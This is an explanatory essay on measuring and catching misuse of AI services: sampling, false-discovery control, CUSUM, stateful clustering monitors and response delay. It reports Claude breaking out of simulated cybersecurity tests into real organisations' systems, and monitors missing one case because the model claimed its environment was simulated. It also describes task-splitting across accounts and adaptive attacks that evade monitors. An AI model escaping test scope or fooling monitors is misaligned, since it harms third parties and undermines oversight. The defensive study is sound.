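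The image-sharing company Pinterest has run daily estimates of this kind for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company measures the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. A language model labels the sampled posts, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. The system samples more of the posts that a classifier scores as risky, then gives each of them less weight in the estimate to compensate.

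An AI company could do something similar. Suppose a classifier rates 100,000 of the day's 10 million outputs as high-risk. Reviewers read 1,500 of those and 1,500 of the other 9.9 million. They find 30 harmful outputs in the high-risk sample and none in the other. Each output in the high-risk sample represents about 67 high-risk outputs, so the reviewers estimate that the day's outputs included 2,000 harmful ones. If that estimate were correct, an ordinary random sample of 3,000 outputs would probably have contained no harmful ones.

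The method makes better use of reviewers' time but reveals little about what the classifier misses. Finding no misuse in 1,500 low-risk outputs puts an upper bound of about 0.2% on the misuse rate, so the 9.9 million could still include nearly 20,000 harmful outputs. A single harmful output in that sample would have added 6,600 to the estimated number of harmful outputs.

False flags also inflate the estimate when misuse is rare. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, a labelling model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles a true share of 0.1%. If the company knows the model's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, it can correct the result:

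true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

If the measured share is 0.19%, recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the corrected share is 0.1%. If the false-positive rate is actually 0.05%, the corrected share should be 0.16%, and if it is 0.15%, the corrected share should be about 0.04%. Measuring a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes roughly 15,000 harmless examples with reliable labels, so a company that uses a model to reduce human review still needs a lot of it.

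### Limiting false accusations

Once a batch is closed, a company can also compare all its accounts before it acts against any of them. Suppose an audit gives each of a million accounts a p-value, the probability that an honest account would look at least as suspicious. If investigators open a case on every account with a p-value of 0.1% or less, they can expect to investigate about 1,000 honest accounts. If misuse is rare, cases against honest accounts will far outnumber cases against misusers, as with flags on single outputs.

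The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a rule in 1995 that limits the share of such mistakes. Investigators rank the accounts from the lowest p-value to the highest and try each p-value as a cut-off. With *m* accounts and a cut-off of *p*, they can expect to flag at most *m* × *p* honest accounts. They divide this number by the total number of accounts they would flag, then choose the highest cut-off at which the result is within a set limit, such as 10%.

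Here is an example with ten accounts, of which the four not shown have higher p-values and exceed the limit.

| Account | p-value | Honest accounts expected at this cut-off | As a share of accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1% |
| B | 0.008 | 0.08 | 4% |
| C | 0.034 | 0.34 | 11.3% |
| D | 0.036 | 0.36 | 9% |
| E | 0.090 | 0.90 | 18% |
| F | 0.220 | 2.20 | 37% |

D is the last account within the 10% limit, so the investigators flag A, B, C and D. They include C even though stopping there would have exceeded the limit. If the p-values are accurate and the accounts are independent, the share of honest accounts among those flagged will average no more than 10% over many audits, though it can be higher in any one audit.

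Whether an account is flagged can depend on the results for other accounts. If D's p-value had been 0.05, the investigators would have flagged only A and B, although nothing about C had changed. Investigators need the results for every account to apply the rule in this form, so it suits a batch audit. The rule also becomes stricter when misuse is rare. To flag 100 accounts out of a million at the 10% limit, the investigators would need a cut-off of 0.001%, a hundredth of the cut-off that produced 1,000 false cases.

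The rule can't correct inaccurate p-values. For example, a company that ignored the correlation between an account's items would calculate very low p-values for many honest accounts, and the rule would flag them. Even when the rule works as intended, a 10% error rate may be acceptable for choosing which accounts to investigate but too high for closing them.

### Searching the wrong records

An audit can miss misuse by leaving out the records that contain it, even if it judges every record it includes correctly. Anthropic made this kind of mistake in 2026 when it searched transcripts from its tests and training for harmful behaviour by its own models. A search of customer traffic for misuse could fail in the same way.

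After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude was supposed to attack only simulated targets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

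The review had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in that set. The incident happened in January, before the first review.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

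Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the search worked, but four cases are too few to measure recall. The cascade also looked for only one kind of problem. Claude did not review the 472 million transcripts that showed no sign of internet access, so the search could not have found other kinds of harmful behaviour in them.

A second review, done after the run, can also miss incidents. Anthropic tested some of its newer offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after a run, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They caught two but missed the one Anthropic considered most worrying. The model in that run had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this claim as true.

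## Can totals be kept up to date while outputs are still arriving?

If a misuse campaign begins at one in the morning, a daily audit of outputs can't reveal it until the following day. A running total can reveal it sooner, because the system updates the total with every output. Whether a company can replace part of the audit with a running total depends on how much data the system must store to add each new output.

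### What the system has to remember

To update a count, the system adds 1 to the old count without rereading earlier items. A sum works the same way, and an average needs only a sum and a count. For a maximum, the system keeps the larger of the old maximum and the new value. Servers in different places can each keep totals like these and combine them later.

Counting distinct items takes more memory than keeping a running total. Suppose a company wants to know how many accounts have used a certain prompt. For an exact count, the system needs a list of those accounts so that it counts each one only once. For an approximate count, it can use a hash function, which turns each account's name into a random-looking number between 0 and 1 and always gives the same number for the same name. The system keeps only the 1,000 smallest distinct numbers. If the largest of these is 0.02, about 1,000 accounts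 fall in the lowest fiftieth of the range, so there are probably about 50,000 in all. The typical error is about 3%, however many accounts there are.

An exact ranking needs every score, because a new item can rank anywhere in the order. Clustering from scratch, as Clio does, needs every embedding. One new conversation can shift the centre of a cluster and so change which cluster older conversations belong to.

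### Windows and late records

A count that never resets mixes today's activity with last year's, so systems usually count within a window of time. *The Dataflow Model* (Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, describes three common kinds. Fixed windows follow one another, such as one for each hour. Sliding windows overlap, such as hour-long windows that start every minute. A session window covers one user's burst of activity and ends after a set period of inactivity.

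The choice between fixed and sliding windows can decide whether an alarm goes off. Suppose the limit is 50 requests an hour and an account sends 60 between 9:45 and 10:15, half of them before 10:00. If the windows are fixed and start on the hour, two of them contain 30 requests each, so neither reaches the limit. If a new one-hour window starts every minute, at least one contains all 60 requests, but the system has to count each request in 60 windows. Sliding windows can also require more memory. When a request becomes too old, the system can subtract 1 from a count, but if that request had the highest score, the system can't find the next highest unless it has kept the other scores.

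Records may also arrive late. A server that loses its connection at 10:50 may not deliver its records until 11:20. Akidau and colleagues distinguish between event time, when something happened, and processing time, when the system observes it. The system judges whether a window is complete using a watermark, which is an estimate of the event time up to which all records have arrived. Some records may still arrive after the watermark has passed their event time, and a single slow record can hold the watermark back for all the others.

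The Dataflow model therefore lets a system release several versions of the same total. It might release one every minute, another when the watermark reaches the end of the window, and a correction for each late record. Suppose a session ends after 30 minutes without a request. An account sends 30 requests between 1:00 and 1:20 and 30 more between 2:10 and 2:30, so the system reports two sessions of 30. Then a record of one more request, sent at 1:45, arrives late. That request is 25 minutes from each session, so the system merges all three into one session of 61 requests. It must also withdraw the two totals of 30, or a program that adds up the session totals will count 121 requests.

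Google's abuse-detection systems often act before all the records have arrived. They can do so once a set percentage has probably come in. According to Akidau and colleagues, processing most of the data quickly is much more useful for detecting abuse than processing all of it slowly.

Fast totals still have to be reliable. One Google team ran a fast system that sometimes gave wrong results and a nightly batch job that produced correct ones. Its customers gradually stopped trusting the fast results, and the team rebuilt the system to make them reliable. Reviewers of misuse might lose trust in the same way if a nightly recount withdrew many of the day's alarms.

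### Adding up faint evidence

Any fixed window is a compromise. An hour may contain too little of a slow campaign, while a month of earlier activity can hide a campaign that began yesterday. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a test that needs no fixed window. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. After each item, the system updates one number:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *ℓ*ₜ).

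Here *ℓ*ₜ is the item's log-likelihood ratio. To calculate it, the system divides the probability of the item's score under misuse by its probability under harmless use, then takes the logarithm. The result is positive if the score is more likely under misuse and negative if it is more likely under harmless use. The system raises an alarm when *S* rises above a threshold, *h*.

Suppose again that scores follow a bell curve and misuse raises each one by 0.1 standard deviations. For a score *x* standard deviations above the harmless average,

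*ℓ* = 0.1*x* − 0.005.

A score of 2 adds 0.195 to the sum, and a score of 0 subtracts 0.005. On average, the sum falls by 0.005 per item under harmless use and rises by 0.005 under misuse. Without the reset at 0, an account's sum would be about −500 after 100,000 harmless items and would take about 100,000 harmful items to get back to 0.

Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis (2014), in *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem*, give formulas for CUSUM that treat the sum as moving continuously, like a particle in Brownian motion. If misuse shifts the scores by *δ*, then

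average items to detection = (2 / *δ*²) × (*h* − 1 + e^(−*h*)),

average items to a false alarm = (2 / *δ*²) × (e^*h* − *h* − 1).

With *δ* = 0.1 and *h* = 7, CUSUM raises an alarm after about 1,200 misuse items on average and gives a false alarm about once every 218,000 harmless items. The 1,200 figure is for the slowest case, in which the sum is at 0 when the misuse begins. Raising *h* by 0.69 roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds only about 140 items to the delay.

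The batch test described earlier caught 97% of such campaigns but had to wait for 2,500 items. CUSUM is about twice as fast at this threshold, but it also raises more false alarms. Testing consecutive batches of 2,500 with a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces an average of one false alarm per 2.5 million harmless items. To match that, CUSUM needs a threshold of about 9.4, which increases its average delay to about 1,690 items. That is still faster than the batch test, which takes about 2,830 items on average to detect a continuing campaign that starts at a random point. Most such campaigns begin partway through a batch, so their first items are mixed with harmless ones.

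The delay depends strongly on the size of the shift. In *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) calculated the delay for separate items instead of continuous motion, with one false alarm per 10,000 harmless items.

| Shift in standard deviations | Average items to detection |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,637 |
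| 0.1 | 605 |
| 0.5 | 49 |
| 1 | 15 |

For a shift of 0.1, the continuous formula gives 582 items at the same threshold, so it is slightly optimistic. Moustakides proved in 1986 that no test with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. His proof assumes that items are independent and that the score distributions before and after the change are known.

Real customers don't fit those assumptions well. If a chemistry student's harmless scores average just 0.05 standard deviations above those of other customers, the sum no longer tends to fall. At *h* = 7, a false alarm would come after about 4,900 items instead of 218,000. The company could compare each account with its own past, but an account used for misuse since its first day has no harmless past for comparison.

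CUSUM stores only one number per account, so a company can run it on every account at once. Zhang and colleagues studied a system that raises an alarm as soon as any one of several streams does. They proved that, as false alarms become rarer, the system's delay in detecting the first change approaches the shortest possible, even when the streams' random variation is correlated. But this helps only if the misuse shows up in one stream. If a campaign of 2,500 items is spread evenly over 25 accounts, the shift adds only about 0.5 to each account's sum, far below the threshold of 7.

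### Limiting false cases without a full list

A company with 10 million exchanges a day would get about 46 false alarms daily at a rate of one per 218,000 harmless items. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule limits the share of flags that are false alarms, but only when the batch is complete. If the company applied the rule again whenever another account arrived, it might have to reverse earlier decisions, as Robertson, Wason and Ramdas explain in *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022).

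Online methods instead set a limit for each account using only the results so far. Robertson and colleagues compare this to spending a budget. Each test uses up some of the permitted error, and each flag restores some, because a longer list of flags can include more mistakes without exceeding the permitted share. If flags restored none, the limits would shrink towards zero, and the system would eventually flag almost nobody.

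The ten accounts from the earlier audit can also be tested as they arrive, with a 10% limit on the share of honest accounts among those flagged. One online rule flags a new account if its p-value is at most 0.01 × (the number of accounts already flagged + 1). The rule flags account A, whose p-value of 0.001 is below the threshold of 0.01, and then B, whose p-value of 0.008 is below the new threshold of 0.02. The threshold then rises to 0.03, so the rule doesn't flag C or D, whose p-values are 0.034 and 0.036. The audit of the closed batch flagged all four accounts.

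Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, recover those lost cases by letting the system flag an account that it passed earlier. Here, the system finds the largest number *k* such that at least *k* of the accounts so far have p-values of 0.01 × *k* or less. When C arrives, *k* is 2, so C passes. When D arrives, all four p-values are below 0.04, so *k* rises to 4 and the system flags both C and D. It never withdraws a flag. A company can then investigate C, but it can't take back anything it has already released to C.

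The equal steps of 0.01 assume that the company knows ten accounts will arrive. If accounts keep arriving indefinitely, the steps have to shrink so that their sum never exceeds 10%. The 10% guarantee also applies only at times fixed in advance. If investigators use the results to decide when to stop, for example at the hundredth flag, Fischer and colleagues' bound rises to about 33%.

### Reading one conversation as it grows

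A split task usually ends long before a running sum of scores can detect it. With the shift of 0.36 standard deviations per request estimated earlier for the biology questions, CUSUM would need about 93 requests to reach a threshold of 7, but a typical task in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has seven requests.

A sequential monitor may need far fewer requests to detect misuse, because it checks each new request together with the earlier ones in the same conversation. Reprocessing the whole conversation each time would take a lot of computation, as it does for in-stream checks, but the monitor can avoid most of this by saving the results of earlier computation.

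Brown and colleagues tested a standard monitor that reads the whole current conversation. At modest false-positive rates, it caught nearly every security task that was split within one conversation, but few that were split across accounts. In a later exercise, in which people tried to defeat the researchers' own stateful monitor, it caught all 29 sessions with a task split within one conversation. With so few sessions, the true recall could be as low as 90%.

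In the same exercise, the stateful monitor flagged requests more often when it had 2,000 to 8,000 earlier tokens from the conversation than when it had fewer than 2,000, but the rate did not rise further with more than 8,000. The rate did keep rising as related activity accumulated in other conversations, which a monitor limited to one conversation can't read.

### Linking requests from different accounts

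The monitor has to find the few related requests among everyone else's. First, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, gives each new request a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on the conversation so far. Another program turns the same text into an embedding and compares it with the centre of every existing cluster of requests. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and the system adjusts the centre slightly. Otherwise, the request starts a new cluster.

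The system keeps a list of each cluster's most suspicious requests, without duplicates. It calls the language model again to review requests from several conversations together if the new request is suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster's *k* highest scores add up to more than a threshold. For example, if *k* is 5 and the threshold is 2.5, five requests that each score 0.55 add up to 2.75 and trigger a review, even though each one alone might not have. This second kind of review also requires at least *k* earlier requests above a minimum score, so one or two very high scores can't trigger it.

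The model then reads the new request and the most suspicious earlier ones, and allows or refuses the new one. It is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse requests just because they mention software vulnerabilities.

Matching a request to a cluster takes much less computation than clustering everything again. For embeddings of *d* numbers and *N* earlier transcripts in *M* clusters, Brown and colleagues compare the computation needed as follows, leaving out constant factors.

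| Method for each new request | Cost | With *d* = 1,000, *N* = 1 million, *M* = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster all transcripts again | *d* × *N*² | 1,000 trillion operations |
| Compare with every transcript | *d* × *N* | 1 billion |
| Compare with every cluster centre | *d* × *M* | 5 million |

The first row assumes a method that compares every pair of transcripts. One pass of k-means, which Clio uses, would take only about 5 trillion operations in this example, but that is still a million times as many as matching the new request to a cluster. Matching saves less computation if the number of clusters grows as fast as the traffic, and each additional cluster takes up memory.

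The drawback of this speed is that early decisions can persist. The online monitor merges clusters that repeatedly match the same requests, but it doesn't reconsider every earlier match. A full re-clustering can regroup old conversations when new ones show a better way to group them.

### How much memory helps

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 tasks taken from difficult security exercises, each split across several accounts. They inserted the attacks at random into harmless records of coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test five times with different sets of these records. The standard monitor used the same language model and safety instructions but read only one conversation at a time.

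| Harmless traffic relative to attacks | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Standard, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |

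In the direct comparison at 1.47%, memory raised recall by about 11 percentage points, which is five or six more of the 50 campaigns caught. At 85% recall, the monitor with memory interrupted fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the one without. The repeated tests changed the harmless traffic but not the number of tasks, so they provide little evidence of how the monitor would perform against other kinds of attack.

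It also caught campaigns earlier. At the more sensitive setting, with 100 times more harmless traffic, its time to detection at the slow end of the range was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor with 68.3% recall. Part of that difference comes from catching more campaigns, because the researchers counted a missed campaign's full length as its time to detection.

About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor, because the system seldom called the model for a second reading. For a company with 10 million requests a day, the remaining 1% would still be 100,000 slower requests a day. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed for the first score, because both monitors have a language model read every request. A company could probably reduce that computation with a probe, but Brown and colleagues did not test one in this role.

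Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. The researchers used the results to improve the design, for example by matching each request to several related clusters instead of only the nearest one. The monitor also caught repeated attempts to get past a model's safeguards, because people reused variations of the same attempt on different accounts. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that a monitor of this kind stops most existing automated attacks when they are unmodified, but that attackers who adapt to it can still succeed.

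### From simulated traffic to real customers

The false-positive rates in these tests are high for a commercial service. Anthropic's final classifier system would have refused about 0.05% of production traffic, and the 1.47% measured here is 29 times as much. However, the two figures use different units, because Brown and colleagues count a whole conversation as a false positive if the monitor refuses any part of it. If conversations averaged ten exchanges, a refusal rate of 0.05% per exchange could affect up to 0.5% of conversations, and the gap could shrink to about threefold. The comparison is also inexact because Anthropic's figure comes mostly from ordinary use and a system focused on weapons, while Brown and colleagues looked for cyber misuse in traffic full of programming work.

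Even so, at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them. The rate might be higher among security professionals, because the researchers' policy forbids the kind of exploit exercises that many of them use for training, and the instructions to the second reader include a warning that it may block legitimate defensive work. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.05% would require stricter thresholds, which would also reduce recall.

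Real misuse is also much rarer than in the simulation. Even with 100 times as much harmless traffic as harmful, about 1% of the simulated traffic is harmful, which is about a thousand times the share in the earlier example of 100 harmful exchanges in 10 million. The stateful monitor's advantage already shrank in the tests as harmless traffic grew.

One likely reason is that harmless requests collect in the same clusters as harmful ones. Suppose 1% of harmless requests score above 0.5. A cluster of 100 harmless requests would contain about one such score, and a cluster of 10,000 would contain about 100. If five such scores triggered a second reading, nearly every large cluster would get one. The company could require more evidence, but a campaign of seven requests might never provide enough. It could also make the clusters narrower, but then a single campaign would be more likely to be split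 across several clusters.

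## How soon must misuse be caught for the catch to matter?

A running aggregate can raise an alarm hours before a daily audit does. How much those hours matter depends on how quickly the misuse does harm and whether anyone can undo the harm.

A single output or action can do lasting harm. Once a user has copied instructions for making a poison, the company can't remove that copy by deleting the conversation. If an agent sends a firm's customer records to a thief, nobody can undo the theft. Pramod and colleagues use stolen data as their example of why catching misuse after the fact may not be enough.

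Other harm builds up over time. A fraudster writes to one victim after another, a spammer posts thousands of advertisements, and an intruder may spend weeks moving through a network. The first victim's money may be gone for good, but a ban still protects the people the fraudster has not yet reached.

A company that catches misuse late can still ban the account, warn victims and train its classifier on the outputs it missed. A ban helps most when most of the misuse is still to come. A warning helps if victims can act in time, for example by changing a stolen password before the thief uses it. It helps less with leaked medical records, because victims can't change their medical history. When all the harm came from one output, the main benefit of catching it may be a classifier that is better at stopping the next user who tries something similar.

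The harm can also come long after the output. A person might get the outline of a weapon recipe in one exchange, then need months to buy materials and make the steps work, with many more questions for the model along the way. A ban in the second week cannot take back the outline, but it stops the person from asking the remaining questions, and a report to the police may end the project.

### Where an audit's delay comes from

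Before an audit can lead to a ban, the company has to wait for the batch to close, process it and review the flagged accounts. If misuse is equally likely to begin at any time, the average wait for the batch to close is half the interval between audits. The average delay is therefore

*D* = *I* / 2 + *P* + *R*,

where *I* is the interval, *P* is the processing time and *R* is the review time.

Suppose an account sends 30 harmful requests an hour for 48 hours, or 1,440 in all. A flow check that blocks 90% of them, with each miss independent of the others, lets 144 through. A daily audit leads to a ban after 20 hours on average, made up of a 12-hour average wait for the next audit, 2 hours of processing and 6 hours of review. By then the account has received 600 harmful outputs. With both in place, 60 get through, because the ban limits the account to 600 requests and the flow check misses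 10% of those.

The blocker's misses may not be independent. If the user has found a wording that the blocker always misses, all 1,440 requests get through with the blocker alone. The audit still caps the total at 600, as long as it doesn't use the same classifier to recognise the requests.

The 600 is an average. If the misuse begins just after a batch closes, the ban comes 32 hours later, after 960 outputs. The formula's figures for misuse that begins just before a batch closes, 8 hours and 240 outputs, are too low because that batch would contain hardly any of the account's requests. Suppose the audit needs 100 harmful requests in one batch to detect the account. Misuse that begins in the last 3 hours and 20 minutes of a day then goes undetected until the next day's audit. This raises the average delay by 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the average number of outputs from 600 to 700.

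The next table leaves out that complication and shows what a company gains by auditing more often.

| Method | Average wait + processing + review | Harmful outputs released | With the 90% blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly audit | 84 + 2 + 6 = 92 hours | 1,297 | 130 |
| Daily audit | 12 + 2 + 6 = 20 hours | 600 | 60 |
| Hourly audit | 0.5 + 2 + 6 = 8.5 hours | 255 | 26 |
| Running aggregate that flags at once | 0 + 0 + 6 = 6 hours | 180 | 18 |

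The weekly audit usually finishes after the account has sent everything it was going to send, so it prevents only about a tenth of the misuse. Moving from daily to hourly audits shortens the delay by 11.5 hours. With hourly audits, review takes up most of the remaining delay, and even an instant alarm shortens it by only another 2.5 hours.

To respond in under six hours, the company has to act before a person reviews the case, for example by temporarily suspending the account. At the slow end of its range, the live clustering monitor of Brown and colleagues took about 25 harmful steps to detect a campaign, which would be 50 minutes at this account's rate. An automatic suspension at that point would prevent most of what gets through during a six-hour review. False alarms would also lock out honest customers, though a few hours' suspension harms them less than a ban.

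The length of the misuse matters as much as the delay. A ban after 20 hours prevents 97% of a steady 30-day campaign, 58% of a 48-hour one, and none of one that lasts a single afternoon.

### When one success is enough

Reducing 1,440 harmful outputs to 60 is a large improvement against spam, but it achieves little if a single output contains everything the user needs. If the blocker misses each attempt with a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

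1 − 0.9ⁿ.

This account makes 30 attempts in an hour, after which the chance is about 96%. The daily audit leads to a ban 19 hours later on average.

A blocker with 99% recall would reduce the chance of a harmful output in the first hour to 26%, but a user who kept going for 48 hours would almost certainly succeed. The company can also treat blocked attempts as evidence of misuse and suspend the account at the third one. A user facing the original 90% blocker would then get a harmful output before being suspended only 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and a user facing the 99% blocker only 3% of the time. The rule does not stop a user whose wording the blocker always misses, because that user is never blocked. It can also suspend honest security professionals and biologists, whose work sets off more false alarms than most people's.

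### Delay in a published safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary company whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The company blocks harmful exchanges, suspends accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests, and bans users who continue after a warning.

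The safety case counts a ban as lost time. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The company doesn't ban them, since that would disrupt the test, but it tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. To find out how much to add, another team tries to get new accounts past the company's identity checks. The result is *E*(*r*), the extra time the safeguards add to getting *r* requests answered.

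Suppose a person would make *Q* requests a day to an unprotected model. Clymer and colleagues assume that

chance of success after *r* / *Q* + *E*(*r*) days with safeguards = chance after *r* / *Q* days without them.

For 60 requests at two a day, *r* / *Q* is 30 days. If the safeguards add 60 days, the person has to work 90 days for the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then. The researchers combine these chances with estimates of how long people are willing to keep trying, how many try each year and how much damage a success would do.

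The formula has no separate term for the time between misuse and a ban, although that time determines how many bans a person faces. Suppose a replacement account takes a week to get, and a person can hold only one at a time. If each ban comes after one day, an account yields two answers, so the person needs 30 accounts to get all 60 answers and loses 203 days waiting for the 29 replacements. If each ban comes after five days, the person needs six accounts and loses 35 days. If the first ban comes after 30 days, the person already has all 60 answers. Someone who could open several accounts at once would lose much less time in the first two cases.

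Clymer and colleagues model how a company responds when someone finds a way past its safeguards. Every 24 hours, the hypothetical company retrains its model and classifiers on newly discovered methods. In their safety case, they assume that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so a person who finds a gap gets about three useful answers before the next update, if the company has learned of the gap by then. The account that sends 30 requests an hour could get up to 720 answers in the same time. A daily update may therefore be fast enough for a slow weapons project but much too slow for spam.

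If the updates don't close the gap, the company has a month to improve its safeguards or restrict access to the model. To see whether a month is short enough, the researchers simulated a deployment in which every safeguard suddenly stopped working. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit. It rose slowly because they assumed that a novice needs at least two weeks, and often far longer, to cause large-scale harm.

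The three-month figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the simulation assumes that news of the gap would not lead more people to attempt misuse. They write that a month would be too slow if a user could cause large-scale harm within a few days, and they leave open how to make a safety case for such fast harms.

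### Flagging an agent in time

An agent may go from its first harmful step to its last in minutes. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts to measure whether monitors flag the harm within that time, and tested 17 monitor configurations on it. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within the "harm window", which runs from the first message in which the agent commits to a harmful action to the tool call that carries out the overall goal.

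In the password-stealing example described earlier, the agent drafts the deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. A first flag at message 14 earns no credit because an unsent draft does no harm, and a first flag at message 71, the last message, is too late.

On split tasks, where the median window is ten messages long, the monitors were much better at recognising harmful transcripts than at timing their flags. The next table shows four configurations that all used the language model Gemma 4. The researchers set each threshold in advance on separate harmless transcripts, aiming for a false-positive rate of 10%.

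| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | First flag in window | Early | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 33% | 44% | 1% | 22% |
| The whole conversation, for harmful intent | 0.96 | 4% | 89% | 1% | 6% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 21% | 74% | 1% | 4% |
| Quotes that another model call picks from the conversation | 0.95 | 38% | 52% | 2% | 8% |

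The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. AUC doesn't measure when a flag comes, so a monitor can do well on it by giving high suspicion scores from the start of every harmful transcript. When the researchers instead chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the test data, the four monitors placed their first flag in the window on 33%, 17%, 43% and 50% of harmful transcripts. With another language model, the best configuration reached 54%.

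Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. In the configurations with a reported breakdown, no more than 3% of harmful transcripts got their first flag after the window had closed. The researchers examined 21 flags that came more than one message early. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or looking for a target's login details. Two were on steps already harmful, where the window should probably have opened sooner, and one was a mistake. Many early flags narrowly missed the window. Opening it four messages sooner would raise the best monitor's score from 50% to 63%, and opening it 16 messages sooner would raise it to 86%.

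How much harm an early flag does depends on how the company responds to it. If the company only takes a closer look, a warning during preparation is better than one after the email has gone out. If the company ends the session, it will also stop people whose work merely resembles preparation, such as IT staff drafting genuine security notices.

Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses to take the first harmful step. With most language models, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A company looking for misuse might still want to know about the account, since the user was partway through a harmful task.

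The windows are approximate. One language model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the results of their tool calls, and another decided where the windows for split tasks open. When a model from a different company repeated that judgement on 40 transcripts, it chose exactly the same message in 27. The benchmark also measures time in messages, so it doesn't show how many minutes a company would have. If an agent wrote a message every six seconds, a ten-message window would last one minute. People couldn't complete a review in that time, so the monitor would have to be able to pause the agent by itself.

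### Outputs that customers can wait for

Some customers don't need answers immediately. A shop that wants a model to sort 50,000 reviews by topic can send them all in the evening and collect the results in the morning. AI companies sell this service through batch interfaces, usually at half the normal price. "Batch" here refers to how customers submit requests and is unrelated to batch audits.

According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, a customer can submit up to 100,000 requests at once and collect the results when all have finished, or after 24 hours. Most batches take less than an hour. OpenAI's *Batch API* describes a similar service for up to 50,000 requests, where the customer downloads a file of outputs when the batch is complete. According to Google's *Batch API*, the target is 24 hours, but most jobs finish much sooner. Microsoft also aims for 24 hours but lets longer jobs continue.

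Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers streaming for batch requests, so the customer reads nothing while the model is writing. A company could therefore check every finished response before releasing it. It could also examine the whole batch together, which ordinary customers would not wait for. If the account in the earlier example sent its 1,440 requests as one batch, an audit that recognised the pattern before release would stop all of them, whereas the daily audit lets 600 through.

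There would even be time for human review. A check that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless responses would flag about 25 in a batch of 50,000, and one reviewer spending five minutes on each would finish in about two hours. A customer used to waiting less than an hour would notice the delay, but it fits easily within the 24 hours. The total work would not shrink, though, and a company with 10 million such requests a day would still face the hundreds of hours of reading calculated earlier.

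Neither OpenAI's guide nor its *Batch API FAQ* mentions a check for misuse between the end of processing and the release of the results. The guide lists the stages a batch can go through, such as "validating", "in progress" and "finalizing", and describes "finalizing" only as preparing the results. These omissions are weak evidence about what OpenAI does, because it may run its usual classifiers on each response without describing them in a guide for developers. Anthropic processes the requests in a batch independently, so examining them together would be an additional step.

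A company that held results for checking would also have to hold partial ones. When a customer cancels an OpenAI batch, or the batch runs out of time, the customer still receives the responses the model has finished.

Batch interfaces also leave records for later audits. Anthropic has to store the prompts and outputs until the customer collects the results, and keeps them for up to 29 days unless the customer deletes them sooner. Its zero-retention arrangement does not cover batch processing. OpenAI lets zero-retention customers use its batch interface, but it keeps their files. OpenAI's output files expire after 30 days by default, and customers can shorten this to as little as one hour. A daily audit would normally still find these files, but it would miss any that a customer had set to expire before it ran.

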